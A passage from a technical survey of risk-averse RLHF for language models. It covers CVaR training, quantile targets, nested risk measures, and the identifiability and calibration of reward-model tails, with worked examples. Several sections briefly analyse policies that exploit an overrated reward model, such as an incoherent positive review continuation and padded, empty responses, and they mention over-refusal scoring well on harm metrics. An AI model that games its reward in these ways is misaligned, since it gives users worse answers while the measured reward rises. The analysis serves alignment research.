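Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model, continues a text. The aim was to continue film reviews from IMDB positively, and to continue text from two partly toxic collections, Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts, without toxicity. They used existing reward models and evaluated the continuations with a sentiment classifier and a toxicity classifier. The table gives average scores on the hardest test prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs. Higher scores are better.

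| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Jigsaw | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation between runs, but the IMDB result is less certain. A single run with GPT-J (6 billion parameters) improved the IMDB score from −1.51 to −1.11.

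A higher sentiment score did not always mean better text. One IMDB prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse policy continued by calling the acting fantastic, which raised the score to +0.69 but made the review incoherent.

Risk-Averse RLHF also beat ordinary RLHF on average over all prompts, and increasing risk aversion by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the IMDB test reward from 1.57 to 1.76. The method therefore did not trade average reward for a better tail. Perhaps training was more efficient because it concentrated on the prompts with the most room for improvement. But the policy also became slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews, which suggests that it had moved farther from the original model, and this could also explain the higher reward. A comparison at equal KL divergence would help separate the two explanations.

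### Hard prompts and bad responses

The table above shows scores for difficult prompts, whereas the painkiller problem is about rare bad responses to an ordinary prompt. This difference also matters in training, because Chaudhary and colleagues rank responses across all the prompts in a batch.

Suppose that, in a batch of 20 responses, ten answer a question about a medicine and ten continue a hostile comment. Nine of the medicine answers score 8, and one dangerous answer scores 2. Nine of the continuations are harmless but score only 1, because the comment itself lowers the score, and one insulting continuation scores 0. The lowest tenth of the batch consists of the insult and one harmless continuation. Even the lowest half contains only continuations, so training never uses the dangerous answer.

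Taking the lowest tenth for each prompt would select the insult and the dangerous answer, because each prompt would have its own threshold instead of sharing one across the batch. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes Risk-Averse RLHF as maximising CVaR for each prompt separately, but the published algorithm ranks the batch as a whole.

Taking the tail over the whole batch makes sense when a score means the same thing for every prompt and developers want to reduce the worst outcomes wherever they occur. Scores from a toxicity classifier are roughly comparable across prompts, but scores from a reward model trained on comparisons are not, because they have no shared zero point. Adding 10 to all the rewards for one prompt could remove that prompt from the batch tail entirely, without changing which responses fall in each prompt's own tail.

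*RiskPO* gives extra weight to low rewards so that a policy learns more from problems it usually fails to solve. It uses the mathematics of risk to improve reasoning, and better reasoning does not show that the policy gives fewer harmful answers.

### How few samples a small α leaves

Estimating a tail for each prompt requires several responses to the same prompt. With 32 responses and α = 0.1, about three fall in the tail. With α = 0.01, the expected number is 0.32, so most prompts contribute nothing.

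As with a small ensemble, the samples may also miss the failure. If the policy gives a dangerous dose 2% of the time, a set of 32 responses will include no dangerous dose about 52% of the time. If it does so once in a thousand responses, the set will miss it about 97% of the time. Choosing a smaller α does not help when the set has no dangerous dose, because there is no bad response to discourage.

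The responses that do fall in the tail make training noisier, because CVaR multiplies their influence by 1/α. For example, suppose we count how many of N responses fall below the true α-quantile and divide by the expected count, αN. For a continuous distribution, this ratio has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 − α)/(αN). With N = 32, its standard deviation is 0.53 at α = 0.1 and 1.76 at α = 0.01, so at the lower level it exceeds the mean.

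*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* proves upper bounds on the squared error of its gradient estimates. The bounds grow roughly as 1/α², where α is the smallest level used in training. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies them by about 100, compared with a factor of 11 in the variance calculation above. The bounds are pessimistic because they must also hold when the threshold is wrong. One part of them shrinks as the policy samples more responses per prompt, but another shrinks only with more prompts, so sampling one prompt thousands of times would not remove all the error.

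Developers can instead search for bad responses deliberately. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* trains a second model to propose low-reward outputs, then makes those outputs less likely under the policy. This could help where ordinary sampling finds no failures, but it can still miss kinds of failure that the second model doesn't learn to produce.

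### A learned threshold and an adjustable risk level

Risk-conditioned RLHF, the method in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, replaces the ranking step with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. A small neural network learns the threshold η in that formula from the prompt and the risk level. Its training rule changes η in proportion to

1 − (share of responses at or below η) / α.

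Suppose α is 0.2 and the policy samples 32 responses. If 10 of them fall below the threshold η, the expression is −0.56 and the network lowers η. If 4 fall below it, the expression is +0.38 and the network raises η. The threshold therefore settles near the α-quantile.

The policy then trains on a modified reward,

η − (η − G)₊ / α,

where G is the response's reward minus its KL charge. With η = 6 and α = 0.2, a response with G = 8 counts as 6, one with G = 5 counts as 1, and one with G = 0 counts as −24. The modified reward is flat above the threshold and five times as steep as the original below it. The policy gradient also includes a small correction, because the KL charge itself depends on the policy.

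This method uses the good responses too, unlike one that keeps only the worst. The good responses get a higher reward than the bad ones, so training can make them more likely from the start. The flat part also limits the benefit of a response that the reward model overrates, at least while the threshold stays the same. If the policy came to give such responses most of the time, the threshold would rise, and so would the limit.

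The other change makes α an input to the policy, so developers can adjust its risk aversion after training. The idea comes from control tasks such as robot navigation, where earlier methods also trained on randomly chosen risk levels. The policy has five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. Another small network determines how to mix the five sets for each value of α. On a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

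Two simpler alternatives worked less well. The first, describing the desired risk level in the prompt, gave less reliable control, even after training with such descriptions. The second blended the outputs of two separately trained policies, neither of which had learned to give balanced responses. In the paper's example, a cautious policy gives a safe, a balanced and an unsafe response 98%, 1% and 1% of the time, and a less cautious policy gives them 1%, 1% and 98% of the time. Averaging the two policies' log-probabilities and rescaling produces a blend that gives the balanced response only about 5% of the time and mostly gives either the safe or the unsafe one.

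Training used levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests used the levels in between. A theorem in the paper shows that if the policy comes within ε of the best achievable CVaR at every training level, it comes within ε + 2Lh at every level between them. Here h is the largest gap between neighbouring training levels, and L limits how quickly CVaR can change with α. The theorem does not guarantee that ε is small. A separate proof shows only that the training algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective, and a better policy may exist elsewhere.

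### Training at one risk level and testing at another

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with five training runs for each method. They covered IMDB, RealToxicityPrompts and Safe-RLHF, a set of prompts where the aim is to avoid 19 kinds of harm. The policy generated 64 responses to each test prompt, and the score at level α was the average reward over the fraction α of them with the lowest rewards. At α = 0.2, this is the average over the 13 worst responses. The score measures how bad the worst responses to each prompt are, unlike the hard-prompt scores of Chaudhary and colleagues.

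The researchers used Risk-Averse RLHF to train separate policies at several fixed risk levels and tested each at other levels as well. The table also includes a policy trained at the test level and the single risk-conditioned policy.

| Policy | Safe-RLHF, tested at 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, tested at 0.8 | IMDB, tested at 0.2 | IMDB, tested at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
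| Trained at 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Trained at 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Trained at 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained at the test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training at too high a level lowered scores on Safe-RLHF. Over the worst fifth of responses, the policy trained at 0.9 scored 5.57, compared with 8.58 for the policy trained at 0.2. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The same pattern appeared on RealToxicityPrompts.

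There is much less evidence that training at too low a level hurts performance. On IMDB, the policy trained at 0.1 scored 0.79 at the 0.8 level, while the matched policy scored 0.91. But the standard deviations between runs were about 0.25, so the difference of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.15 if the runs were independent. On Safe-RLHF, the policy trained at 0.1 scored within about 0.1 points of the matched policy at every test level.

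The Safe-RLHF result fits the earlier argument that a policy can improve its average and its tail together. It does not show that strong risk aversion has no drawbacks, because the score measures only harm, and a policy that refused harmless requests could do well on it. Some of the differences may also come from how well each policy trained. The policy trained at 0.9 did worse at the 0.8 level than the one trained at 0.1, although its training objective was much closer to the test.

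The paper also reports results for larger models, but they add little independent evidence about mismatched levels. For Pythia-2.8B, each of the 20 Safe-RLHF averages for the fixed-level policies is exactly 0.05 higher than the corresponding average for Pythia-70M. The difference is always 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. The Safe-RLHF averages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model are all 0.11 or 0.12 above those for Pythia-70M. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to differ by such constant amounts.

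In another test, the researchers varied the risk level given to the risk-conditioned Pythia-70M but always measured the worst fifth of its responses. On Safe-RLHF the score fell from 8.55 at a risk level of 0.16 to 6.12 at 0.46, so the risk level did control how the policy behaved. In one example from the 2.8-billion-parameter version, the prompt asked how to make a mailman hand over a neighbour's packages. At level 0.2 the policy explained that this was illegal and unethical. At 0.8 it also began by refusing, but then suggested legal action against the mailman if he did not cooperate.

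For most of these results, the same model provided both the training reward and the test score. As a separate check, the researchers had Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter language model from Google, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. On Safe-RLHF, policies trained at the risk level being tested won between 52% and 56% of comparisons with the risk-conditioned policy. Blends of two policies won between 23% and 31%, and an untrained model with a risk instruction in its prompt won about 1% or less.

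The judge's results therefore broadly support the ranking of these methods. But the judge did not assess the badly mismatched policies, such as the one trained at 0.9 and tested at 0.2, so the large difference between 5.57 and 8.58 was measured only by the original scoring model. The researchers leave human evaluation to future work, and suggest asking people to score a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the lowest scores.

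### Setting targets for chosen quantiles

Optimising CVaR improves the worst fraction of responses as a whole. Developers may instead want to specify how good a particular part of the distribution should be. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes quantile-guided alignment, which lets users choose a desired improvement at any quantile. They can do this for several rewards at once, for example by raising a low quantile of safety and the median of helpfulness.

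The method enforces the targets by adding a term to the ordinary RLHF reward. To see why this can work in general, suppose the 0.05-quantile must be at least 4. This holds if fewer than 5% of responses score below 4. That fraction is the average of a quantity that equals 1 for a response scoring below 4 and 0 otherwise. Training can therefore subtract the same penalty from the reward of every response that scores below 4, and raise the penalty until fewer than 5% do.

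A target is easier to explain than a value of α, but because it is set on a quantile, it ignores how bad the responses below that quantile are. In the painkiller example, the policy's 0.05-quantile is already 8, so a target on that quantile would have no effect, whereas CVaR at 0.05 is 4.8 and would rise if the worst responses improved. A target on the 0.01-quantile would detect the problem, but developers would have to know in advance how rare the failure is.

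Wang, Du and colleagues report that their method significantly improved quality in the targeted tails and maintained overall performance in experiments on conversation and code generation. Such targets are well suited to reducing insecure code, since most of a model's programs may be sound while a few contain serious flaws.

### Measuring risk at every token

All the methods so far use a static risk measure, which they apply once, to the rewards of complete responses. A nested risk measure applies the same kind of rule after each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. It assigns a pessimistic value to the possible continuations and uses those values to calculate the value at the previous token.

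The two approaches can give very different scores. Suppose a response has two sentences, each with an independent 10% chance of an error. The reward is 10 with no errors, 5 with one and 0 with two, so it has an 81% chance of being 10, an 18% chance of being 5 and a 1% chance of being 0. The worst tenth of outcomes therefore averages 4.5, which is the static CVaR at level 0.1.

The nested calculation starts from the second sentence, where the worst tenth of outcomes gives a reward of 5 if the first sentence was correct and 0 if it contained an error. It then moves back to the first sentence, which has a 10% chance of containing an error. That case is the worst tenth, so the nested score is 0. This score reflects an error at both steps, which happens only 1% of the time. With ten such steps, it could reflect a sequence of errors with a probability of one in ten billion.

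Nested measures are easier to optimise step by step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, explain that under static measures the best next action generally depends on the earlier history. In the two-sentence example, whether another error falls in the worst tenth depends on whether the first sentence already contained one. Nested measures satisfy a Bellman equation, in which the value of each state depends on the values of the states after it. The comparison is less clear for language models because their state already includes the prompt and all the text so far.

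The choice between static and nested risk measures matters for CVaR but not for entropic risk. If the reward comes at the end, applying entropic risk at every step with the same k gives the same score as applying it once.

The same research group first used nested measures in Ra-DPO, a method based on DPO. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, were mainly concerned with model drift, meaning that training changes a model so much that it loses useful abilities of the reference model. An earlier method, token-level DPO, measures drift at each position in a response with the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π_ref/π) over the tokens that the reference policy might choose. Ra-DPO replaces this average with a risk measure such as CVaR or entropic risk and adds up the results over the response. Its basic loss is

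−log σ(u − δ),

where u is the ordinary DPO reward difference between the preferred and the rejected response. The term δ is β times the drift along the rejected response minus the drift along the preferred one.

Training can lower the loss by reducing drift along rejected responses or by increasing it along preferred ones, so this formula does not penalise total drift. Zhang and colleagues report a better balance between performance and drift than with other methods on IMDB, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

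Ra-DPO addresses a different problem from the occasional dangerous dose. It learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, so a rare harmful answer outside that set contributes nothing to the loss. Limiting drift from the reference policy could even preserve such an answer if that policy already gives it.

Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment is closer to the painkiller problem. It aims to maximise a reward for helpfulness while keeping a separate cost for harm below a limit. Earlier methods of this kind limit the average cost, which lets safe responses compensate for harmful ones. Suppose the limit is 0 and, out of 100 responses, 98 have a cost of −1 and two have a cost of 40. The average is −0.18, so the policy meets the limit despite the two harmful responses. It would fail if the same limit applied to the average cost of the worst 2% of responses, which is 40.

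The method replaces average values with nested risk measures for both reward and cost. It first aligns the policy with the reward and then adjusts it for safety, by updating the probabilities of individual tokens. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this sequence can recover the best policy for the combined problem. They report high helpfulness, strong safety on several sets of harmful prompts and far fewer rare, severe failures. Any stricter limit, nested or static, should reduce harmful responses, so researchers would need to compare the nested measure with an equally conservative static limit before crediting it with the gain.

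## Whether the learned lower tail can be trusted

A pessimistic score depends on the low end of a reward distribution, which is usually the part developers know least about. The score can be misleading for two reasons. The distribution may be unidentifiable, meaning that several distributions with different lower tails fit the training data equally well, and even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine which one is right. Or the data may determine the distribution but the fitted model may be poorly calibrated, for example if 20% of ratings fall below its predicted 0.05-quantile.

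The lower tail is hardest to identify when it reflects disagreement between people, because developers usually have to infer that disagreement from choices. The problem is less serious when the tail reflects variation among sampled responses, because developers can sample the policy as often as they like and only the scores might be wrong.

### Distributions that comparisons cannot tell apart

The mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning gives each response a normal distribution of rewards. It predicts a choice between two responses from the difference between their means, divided by √(σ_a² + σ_b²). Adding 100 to both means doesn't change the prediction, because the difference stays the same. Neither does multiplying both means and both standard deviations by ten, because the factor cancels.

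Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that adding a constant to every mean reward, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive factor, does not change the probability of any comparison. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the level of the rewards or their scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the level is undetermined, because the model fixes the amount of noise in advance. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the unknown constant and factor could differ between prompts.

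How much this matters depends on the risk measure, according to a short check that is not in the paper. The quantile of a normal distribution is μ + zσ, where z depends only on the level. Multiplying the means and standard deviations by c and then adding b to the means changes the quantile to c(μ + zσ) + b. The same change applies to every response to the prompt, so their order stays the same. CVaR also keeps the order, because for a normal distribution it is also the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation.

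A variance penalty can reverse the order of a and b when rewards are multiplied by c, because the variance is multiplied by c squared. Suppose a has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, b has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and λ is 0.3. Then a scores 2.33 and b scores 1.93. If the means and standard deviations are doubled, a scores 3.3 and b scores 3.7, so b now ranks first, although the original and doubled rewards predict the same choices. Entropic risk has the same weakness, because it equals a variance penalty when rewards are normal. Developers could compensate by halving λ, but they cannot tell from the comparisons that the scale has doubled.

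The unknown scale of the rewards does not affect a ranking by quantile, but it still influences how far the policy moves in training, because multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

### Fixing the scale with two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues add judgements of single responses to the comparisons. Each judgement records whether the reward reaches a lower threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂, which amounts to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching the thresholds, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂) be the corresponding values on the standard normal scale. Under the normal model,

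μ − t₁ = σz₁ and μ − t₂ = σz₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the solution:

σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + σz₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7, and a response reaches them with probabilities of 97.7% and 69.1%. Then z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 3/1.5 = 2 and the mean is 8. A single threshold would not be enough, because a mean of 8 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of 1 both give a 97.7% chance of reaching 4.

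Training the reward model minimises the usual loss on comparisons plus a second loss for predicting which of the three bands a response falls into. Fang and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the errors in both the mean and the standard deviation shrink as data accumulates, at a rate limited by the smaller of the two datasets. The thresholds must not be so close together that the two labels are nearly redundant, or so extreme that almost every response gets the same label.

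The solution also assumes a normal distribution. Suppose a response divides people much as the fasting plan does, so that 75% of ratings reach 4 and 65% reach 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The formula gives a mean of 13.3 and a standard deviation of 13.8, which puts the 0.01-quantile at about −19. The two thresholds determine only the mean and standard deviation, so the model's predictions about the tail beyond them depend on the assumed shape.

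In the experiments, the threshold labels came from other models. The researchers scored each response with Skywork, an existing reward model, or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge, and divided the scores into three bands at a low and a high quantile. Each response has a fixed score, so it falls into one band however much people disagree about it. The spread that the reward model learns from these labels therefore reflects how hard it is to predict the other model's score. Information about human disagreement can come only from the comparisons, for which the researchers used the share of annotators who chose each response.

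The reward models had 3 billion parameters and were tested on RewardBench. After training on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model had an accuracy of 79.4% and the normal model without thresholds had 78.7%. With thresholds, the normal model reached between 79.9% and 83.8%, depending on the source of the labels. After training on MultiPref, a smaller dataset, the corresponding figures were 71.7%, 73.2% and between 78.4% and 82.1%. The gains were less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref reached 59.3% and the normal model that used labels from the smaller DeepSeek judge reached 58.2%.

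Identification alone cannot explain the higher accuracy, because accuracy depends on which response has the higher mean, and shifting or rescaling does not change that. The improvement more likely comes from the information about quality in the extra labels, which neither baseline received. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same labels would have been a more informative comparison.

The correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations is more direct evidence that the thresholds changed the learned spread. It was strong without the thresholds and weaker with them. When the correlation is strong, a low quantile adds little information beyond the mean.

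Fang and colleagues also used the reward models trained on MultiPref to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and to choose the best of several sampled responses to each of 500 prompts. UltraRM, a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, scored the results. In PPO, the policies trained with threshold labels kept high scores throughout, while scores soon fell for the normal model without thresholds and for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes. The threshold versions also scored highest in best-of-n selection, and selecting by a lower quantile gave a higher average score than selecting by a higher one.

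That last result supports a pessimistic score, but the responses were scored by another reward model, whose scores may reflect the same preferences as the labels, which also came from models. The result also measures the average score of the chosen responses, not how often a very bad one is chosen.

### What anonymous choices hide

Comparisons reveal even less about the spread if we don't assume a normal distribution. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask whether comparisons can show how much the reward difference between two responses varies from person to person. They assume only that the population contains several types of people, each with its own rewards, and that each person chooses between the two responses according to a model such as Bradley–Terry. The labels are anonymous, so nobody knows which choices came from the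 same person.

Their negative answer covers all M-estimators, which are methods that minimise a sum of losses, one for each data point. Most practical learning methods are M-estimators, including ordinary reward-model training and both versions of distributional preference learning.

In the proof, each comparison adds one of two amounts to the total loss, depending on which response the annotator chose. With enough data, the average loss for a pair is therefore the average of those two amounts, weighted by the shares of people who choose each response. The population's rewards affect the loss only through these shares. If two populations have the same shares but different variances, every M-estimator gives the same variance estimate for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

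For example, two populations can both choose response a 70% of the time but differ in how strongly their members prefer it. In the first, everyone prefers a by 0.85 points and so chooses it 70% of the time. In the second, half of the people choose a 95% of the time and half choose it 45% of the time, which correspond to reward differences of 2.94 and −0.20. The variance of the reward difference is zero in the first population and about 2.5 in the second, and the average is 0.85 in the first and 1.37 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove separately that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine the ranking by average reward, which extends the earlier result of Siththaranjan and colleagues to any continuous model of choice.

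Distributional preference learning can estimate a variance for each response only because it assumes a shape for the distributions and treats the rewards of two responses as independent. People's rewards for two responses are often correlated, since a reader who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike another. If the assumptions are wrong, more comparisons will make the estimated variance more stable without making it correct.

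A little information about annotators helps. Shirali and colleagues suppose that the data links each comparison to another by the same person. A model can then learn J, the probability that one person would choose a on two separate occasions. The variance of the choice probabilities across people is J minus the square of their average. In the uniform population, J is 0.7² = 0.49, so the variance is zero. In the divided population, J is (0.95² + 0.45²)/2 = 0.5525, so the variance is 0.0625.

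They convert this into a variance of rewards by dividing it by the squared slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the average reward difference. For the divided population this gives 2.4, close to the true 2.5. But the calculation requires the average difference, which can't be determined from anonymous choices, and it becomes less accurate as people's rewards vary more. The researchers use the variance to improve DPO's estimate of the average reward, not to make training pessimistic. Their experiments used simulated types of people.

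### Repeated labels and abstentions

A person's choices can vary for reasons other than a stable preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers three explanations for an even split between two responses, all of which look the same in anonymous labels. Everyone might waver and choose at random. Half of the people might firmly prefer one response while the rest firmly prefer the other. Or nobody might have a preference, perhaps because the responses are tied or both unacceptable, but the form requires a choice.

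The share of labels favouring each option doesn't determine how many responses reflect no real preference or how much people persistently disagree. Suppose 70% of labels favour a over b, and people without a preference choose at random when the form forces them to choose. The share of responses that are really ties, refusals or abstentions could then be anywhere from 0% to 60%. If a choice of a counts as +1 and a choice of b as −1, the average choice is 0.4, and the variance between people's own average choices, which measures persistent disagreement, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

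Asking the same person twice reveals persistent disagreement between people. In both of the 70% populations above, two different people disagree 42% of the time. A person asked twice also gives different answers 42% of the time in the uniform population, but only 29.5% of the time in the divided one, because people there are more consistent with themselves than with each other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the different-person and same-person rates, which is 12.5 percentage points in the divided population, is always half the variance that measures persistent disagreement.

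Published agreement rates would be easier to interpret if the same people labeled some comparisons twice. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. If they had also changed their own answers 20% of the time on a second viewing, only the remaining 7 percentage points would suggest stable differences between them. This calculation assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first, so people who remember their first choice would make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

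Developers need both repeated labels and an option to abstain to distinguish noise, persistent disagreement and the lack of a real preference. Abstentions show how many annotators had no real preference, and repeated labels show whether the others disagree persistently. In simulations with 512 ordinary labels per question and up to 64 each of repeated and abstention-enabled labels, only the combination reliably showed whether to average out noise, personalise the response or ask for more information.

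The theoretical guarantee requires far more data. If the quantities for a single question lie 0.1 from the thresholds that separate these three actions, the bound requires about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 ordinary labels to ensure a correct decision with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, but preference datasets often have only a few labels per pair, so in practice a model would have to share information between similar questions.

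Even perfect knowledge of persistent disagreement would leave the lower tail uncertain, because disagreement describes people's choices, not how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who would lose 5 points from a response rejects it 99.3% of the time, and a person who would lose 50 points rejects it practically every time. Their choices are almost identical, but a risk measure such as CVaR treats the two losses very differently.

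### The missing zero point

Even if developers knew exactly how much every person prefers one response to another, they could not calculate a low quantile of a response's value across people, because they could not tell from the difference whether the better response is good or the worse one is bad.

The college-aid assistant from the start of the subject illustrates this, using hypothetical numbers. Mentioning a grant scores 10 points higher than silence for the 20% of users who need it, and 1 point lower for the other 80%, who find it irrelevant. Two sets of rewards fit these differences.

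| Rewards | Response | Users who need the grant (20%) | Other users (80%) | 0.01-quantile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence is neutral for everyone | Mention the grant | 10 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Silence is neutral for everyone | Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence harms those in need | Mention the grant | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Silence harms those in need | Stay silent | −10 | 0 | −10 | −2.0 |

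If silence is neutral, it has the higher 0.01-quantile of reward, at 0 against −1 for mentioning the grant. If silence harms the users who need the grant, mentioning it has the higher 0.01-quantile, at −1 against −10. Each person's reward differences are the same in both cases, and so are the probabilities of all their choices. More comparisons therefore could not show which case holds, even if every annotator were identified and asked a thousand times.

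On average, mentioning the grant scores 1.2 points higher either way. Shirali and colleagues give a general reason. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards never changes that person's choices, so comparisons can determine a ranking only if it stays the same whatever constant is added to each person's rewards. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of people's rewards have this property. This rules out ranking by the minimum across people and, by the same argument, by a low quantile.

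They take this as a reason to use the average reward, although they also call the choice a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Another conclusion is that pessimism about disagreement requires a different kind of data. Developers could measure every reward from a chosen baseline, but the baseline would determine the result, because setting either silence or mentioning the grant to zero for everyone favours that option.

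Developers could separate the two cases by asking users threshold questions of the kind that Fang and colleagues propose, such as whether an answer that omits the grant would leave them badly served. This assumes that different people mean roughly the same thing by "badly served", which is a weaker assumption than a shared numerical scale.

### Checking a quantile against ratings

Once people have rated responses on a fixed scale, developers can check whether a predicted distribution matches the ratings. The simplest test is quantile coverage. For continuous ratings, a predicted quantile at level τ has correct coverage if a fraction τ of the ratings fall at or below it. If a reward model predicts a 0.05-quantile for each of 2,000 responses, about 100 ratings should fall at or below their predicted quantiles. If 300 do, the predicted tail is too optimistic.

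Extreme quantiles are hard to test. With 1,000 ratings, about 10 should fall below a correct 0.01-quantile, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. A reward model's estimate of how often very low ratings occur could therefore be off by half or more and still pass the test.

A reward model with correct coverage can also be useless for deciding which responses to avoid. Suppose half of all responses always get a rating of 8, and the other half get 0 a tenth of the time and 8 otherwise, so 5% of all ratings are 0. A model that predicts a 0.05-quantile of 0 for every response has exactly the right coverage, but it doesn't distinguish the risky half from the safe half.

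Proper scoring rules also reward a model for distinguishing between responses. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true distribution, or the true value of the quantity being predicted, gives the best expected score. The pinball loss is proper for quantiles. In the example, always predicting 0 gives an average loss of 0.38 at level 0.05, while predicting 8 for the reliable half and 0 for the risky half gives 0.18. Averaging the pinball loss over many levels tests the whole distribution. CVaR has no proper scoring rule of its own, so a fair comparison has to score it together with the quantile where the tail starts.

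Published tests of distributional reward models rarely check the coverage of low quantiles. Even Wang and colleagues, who compared predicted distributions with repeated human ratings, measured only the distance between whole distributions.

### How well reward models predict choices

Calibration is harder to test when the spread represents model uncertainty, because nobody observes the true reward. *RewardUQ* therefore tests predicted choices instead. It compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: 20 small output networks on a fixed language model, eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and a DPO-trained model run 20 times with different features randomly switched off.

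Each method gives a reward and an interval around it. The rewards of two responses imply a probability that one beats the other, and the ends of their intervals imply a lowest and a highest plausible probability. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped comparisons by predicted probability. If the model predicts 70% for a group and the favoured response wins only 62% of the time, the error for that group is 0.08. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors, weighted by group size. For the bounds, the error is only the amount by which the observed frequency falls outside them.

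The reward models, which used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, were trained on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench. With the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model, calibration errors were below 0.1 and bound errors below 0.01. Across all settings, calibration errors were typically below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04, although the bound error of the 20-network ensemble rose sharply with the 32-billion-parameter model.

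The researchers ranked the methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the two reward intervals do not overlap. The Bayesian last layer led in most settings but fell behind the 20-network ensemble after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

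These errors are fairly small, but they don't show that a pessimistic score is reliable. Bounds of 0% to 100% would have no bound error, since they always contain the observed frequency. The errors are also averages over groups, so overrated and underrated responses in the same group can cancel out. And a model that predicts 70% in both of the populations described earlier would be perfectly calibrated in both, but its predictions wouldn't show which population is divided.

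*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation. RewardBench differs from the training data, so the test includes some unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't select for responses that the reward model overrates, as policy training does.

### Coverage after the policy changes

A quantile can have correct coverage before policy training and lose it afterwards, even if the reward model stays the same. Suppose 95% of the reference policy's responses are plain and 5% are padded with impressive but empty text. Ratings fall below the predicted 0.05-quantile for 3% of the plain responses and 43% of the padded ones. The overall rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43% = 5%, which is correct for a 0.05-quantile.

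The reward model overrates the lower tail of padded responses, so training a policy to maximize the predicted quantile favours them. If the trained policy gives padded responses 60% of the time, ratings will fall below the predicted quantile 27% of the time. Reaching that share of padded responses requires a KL divergence of only about 1.1 from the reference policy. The original test was correct for the mixture of responses it averaged over, but the trained policy no longer produces that mixture.

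Pan and colleagues' conformal intervals can lose coverage in the same way. Penalising uncertainty may slow the move towards poorly understood responses, but only if the reward model assigns them high uncertainty.

Developers can correct for some of the change by weighting each old rating by the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, both of which are known. In the example, each padded response would count 12 times and each plain one 0.42 times, and the weighted test would correctly put 27% of ratings below the quantile.

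With these weights, 1,000 old ratings give an estimate only about as precise as 136 new ones would, because most of the weight falls on roughly 50 padded responses. The correction fails for responses that the old policy almost never gave. New ratings of the current policy's responses avoid these problems, but developers must collect them again as training continues.

### Certifying a finished system

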